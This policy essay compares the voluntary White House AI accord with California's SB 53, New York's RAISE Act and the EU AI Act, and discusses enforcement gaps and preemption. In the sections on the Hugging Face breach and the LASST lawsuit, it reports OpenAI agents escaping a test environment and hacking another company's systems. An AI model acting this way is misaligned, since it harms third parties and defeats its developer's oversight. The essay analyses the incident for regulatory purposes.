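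The government can still put pressure on the signatories, since it buys their products and examines some of their unreleased models. A company might well hesitate to embarrass a president who also signed the accord. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants, which may not be safety. Anthropic, for example, lost its Pentagon contract because it kept its limits on weapons and surveillance.

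The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. Duball noticed, though, that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission. So a signatory that quietly ignored its auditor would have reason to expect no consequences unless an accident or a leak exposed it.

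### Who is outside

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Two of the largest American technology companies therefore have no deadline under the accord for hiring an auditor. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft has joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in a separate British pledge of ten principles. Its absence from the American accord is therefore not evidence that it rejects voluntary commitments.

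No foreign developer signed either, so the accord does not cover Mistral AI in France or Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot. If the signatories spent months strengthening their controls, these companies could use the time to catch up.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump had not wanted to go much further, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from being ahead, promising to delay dangerous models when it has a clear lead.

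## What law adds and what it cannot supply

The September accord relies on each company to design its own safety controls. The laws on frontier AI largely do the same. They differ from the accord in the consequences for a company that ignores its own controls, and they bind companies that would rather not take part.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. According to the text in AGORA, a framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers, its protection of model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

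When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The company has 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days, to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, or punish safety staff for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger.

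New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to be. She signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

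The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The code of practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet these obligations. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it releases the model. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act. The European Commission can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

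| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
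| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The New York penalty figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers have to pay it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

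The American fines are small. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, while California's is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. A company that expects to gain more than $1 million from an early release could treat a single fine as a cost of doing business, although a lawsuit by the state would also damage its reputation.

It is too early to judge enforcement. The Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

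### A company's own rules, with a penalty attached

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described this mixture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and called it enforced self-regulation. They thought companies could write rules that fit their own business better than any general statute. The company drafts its rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back to be strengthened. Once the rules are approved, breaking them is against the law. The company's own compliance staff enforce the rules, and inspectors check that they do. A head of compliance who is overruled by managers must tell the agency.

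SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company sets its thresholds, but no official decides whether those thresholds are low enough. The company also decides which safeguards each threshold requires, who its outside testers are, and when a model is safe enough to release.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that outsiders will test every frontier model before release, and then skips the test once. It has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. Another company that writes only that it will consider outside testing can skip it every time without breaking its framework, even though it is being much less careful.

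A company may also rewrite its rules. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allowed this because it requires a company to publish and justify a material change, but not to get permission for it. A company that addresses SB 53 in a separate document, as Anthropic does, can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces.

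SB 53 still goes further than voluntary promises because it requires large developers to publish a framework even if they see no need for one. Their rivals can also expect to hear of any material change within 30 days, which gives them slightly better assurance than a policy the developer could quietly ignore.

The European system is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The AI Office does not license models, but it sees the company's framework and reports, and the Commission can act if they are inadequate.

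### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model can therefore break out of a test environment and enter another company's systems without the developer having to report it.

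SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have set a lower threshold for reporting. A developer would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

Besides its reporting rule, SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company manages the risk that a model will get round oversight during internal use. If OpenAI broke its own framework on this point before the hack, the attorney general could sue even though OpenAI had no duty to report the result.

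### Suing OpenAI

A private lawsuit may address conduct that SB 53 missed. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and its controlling foundation in San Francisco (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST relies on an ordinary hacking law that forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data from Hugging Face's systems and introducing a "computer contaminant" into them.

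Under a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the hacking on the agents. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

The hacking law still requires knowledge, so the rule about autonomy does not decide the case. LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI could have known that without knowing that the agents were breaking into another company, so a court could find for either side. LASST is also not the company the agents hacked, and the court may first have to decide whether it is entitled to sue.

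LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). This makes the suit more useful for safety than a claim for money alone. If the suit goes ahead, OpenAI may also have to hand over internal emails and test records, which none of its voluntary commitments requires.

Under liability law, legislators do not have to foresee each danger, but a company can pay only what it has. If a company with $200 billion in assets caused $1 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. The company would therefore have too little reason to prevent such a disaster, so fear of lawsuits cannot fully replace rules that apply before any harm occurs.

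### Models below the computing threshold

Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing than the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

California counts the computing for reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the original run, so Anthropic's models could still have crossed the threshold if Kaplan had left those stages out of his figure. He apparently included them, since *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes a clarification on Twitter that the figure covers later training. A new model built on an older one might still qualify, because the law adds the computing for both. The law does not mention the computing behind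 a large model whose answers a company uses to train a smaller one.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, since training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement concerns most of the year's models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold. But the law's main duties apply to particular models.

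| Rule in SB 53 | Does it apply to a model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| Publish a risk summary on release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, the law only encourages it |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall outside the main duties of SB 53. Anthropic may treat them as carefully as its other models, since its own policy does not use California's threshold, but it would do so voluntarily. The law would protect a safety employee who told the attorney general that they believed one of these models could cause a catastrophe, but the company would have no duty to report an incident involving the same model.

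The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers any of these models above that level. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or reach justify it.

The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 in two years and will no longer exceed the threshold. California's yearly review of its definitions can only produce recommendations, and the legislature would have to make any change. It could lower the threshold, or apply the duties to every highly capable model that a large developer trains. The second option would last longer, but officials would have to decide what "highly capable" means.

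### The case for public oversight

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, wants more than penalties for companies that break their own rules. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) stresses the need to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. He objected that the White House accord let companies define the scope of their own oversight. SB 53 only partly answers that objection, because a company can follow its framework exactly and still accept a risk that the public would reject.

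California may be moving in Wheeler's direction. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) recorded that Newsom had signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. In November his administration published recommendations that go much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

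If the legislature passed such a law, California would decide how much danger is acceptable, a decision SB 53 leaves to the company. The recommendations have no legal force yet. They also assume that officials would use these powers well, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can want fewer limits than a company does. Under public oversight, though, people outside the company can vote officials out or challenge their decisions in court.

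### Whether companies would write the law

Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November plan for federal legislation as "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Anthropic could afford a large compliance department that a start-up could not.

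Sacks has a point about any agency that decides which models may go on sale, because the leading companies would lobby it constantly and it would depend on them for staff. But Amodei's plan also includes a wait before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would hold back the leaders most. SB 53 is less open to Sacks's criticism because its heavier duties apply only to large developers.

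In California, the industry's influence has so far mostly weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. Pho adds that eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened against SB 1047. This is capture too, but a poor argument for leaving safety to companies, since they would then write all of the rules instead of some.

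Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to guard against regulatory capture by giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the right to sue when the regulator fails to act. An industry would then have to win over these groups as well as the regulator. SB 53 does little of this. It allows only the attorney general to seek penalties and keeps incident reports out of public records, so a group like LASST has to rely on other laws.

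### Whether legislators know enough

The gaps in SB 53's reporting and computing provisions support the complaint that legislators do not understand AI well enough to regulate it. In 2025, legislators chose a computing threshold that some frontier models no longer reach.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench policies that do not work, but if they wait too long for evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies check their claims.

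Reporting requirements are a good answer to the objection that officials know too little to regulate AI, because an official needs to know much less to demand a report than to prescribe a safeguard. Verification is still limited, since SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. Certified reviewers could supply some of the missing expertise, and New York's office can revise its rules without waiting for the legislature.

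### Federal override

The federal government may also take away the states' power to regulate AI. Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his aim of avoiding "50 discordant State" standards.

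An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. Congress is a greater threat to state laws. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

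Trump's worry about conflicting state laws is reasonable in general but weaker here, because New York amended its law to match California's. It is also a reason to have one national law, not to have none. A good federal statute would be better than several state ones because it would cover every developer in the country. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with little, the public would again have to rely on companies' promises.

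### Companies abroad

No state can regulate every company whose models might harm its people, but some laws reach companies based elsewhere. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. The AI Act applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. A foreign company can avoid these laws only by staying out of those markets, which few companies with global ambitions would want to do.

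This works less well once a developer publishes a model's weights. People in New York or Paris can download the model even if the developer has no office or assets there for a regulator to reach. Regulators there cannot reach a company at all if it serves only Chinese customers.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to shape AI policy "beyond our borders". Other states have since followed, but a government that copies California's law has to enforce it itself. Only agreements between governments could cover all the main developers.

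### What companies still have to volunteer

Most of what SB 53 requires a company to report is information the company must first find itself. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. The summaries for the emergency office cover assessments that the company designed and carried out. A careless company with nothing to report is therefore hard to distinguish from a safe one under the law.

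Officials also depend on companies for basic facts. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed SB 53 covered models it did not. They learned otherwise because he chose to publish. Outsiders can currently do little more than estimate whether a model is above the threshold. When California reviews its definitions, the Department of Technology must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify this.

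Anthropic has volunteered other information because the world cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research its own models carry out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A legislature that wanted every developer to report such figures could copy this tested format. But Anthropic chose what to measure, and a less candid company could choose measures that made it look good.

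Law can make it riskier for a company to hide what it knows. SB 53 bans misleading statements and protects the staff most likely to notice them. When a company blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. Evaluators working inside the company could go further by looking for dangers that its own staff had missed or preferred not to investigate. But they would still need staff to explain how the systems work and where the weak points are, and that help is hard to compel.

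Ayres and Braithwaite warned that regulators who punish too readily can lose this kind of help, because cooperative companies begin to do only what the law demands. They advised regulators to start with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve. American aviation has encouraged candour since 1976 by letting pilots report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but offers no such protection, so a developer that reports an incident fully may be giving the attorney general evidence that it broke its own framework.
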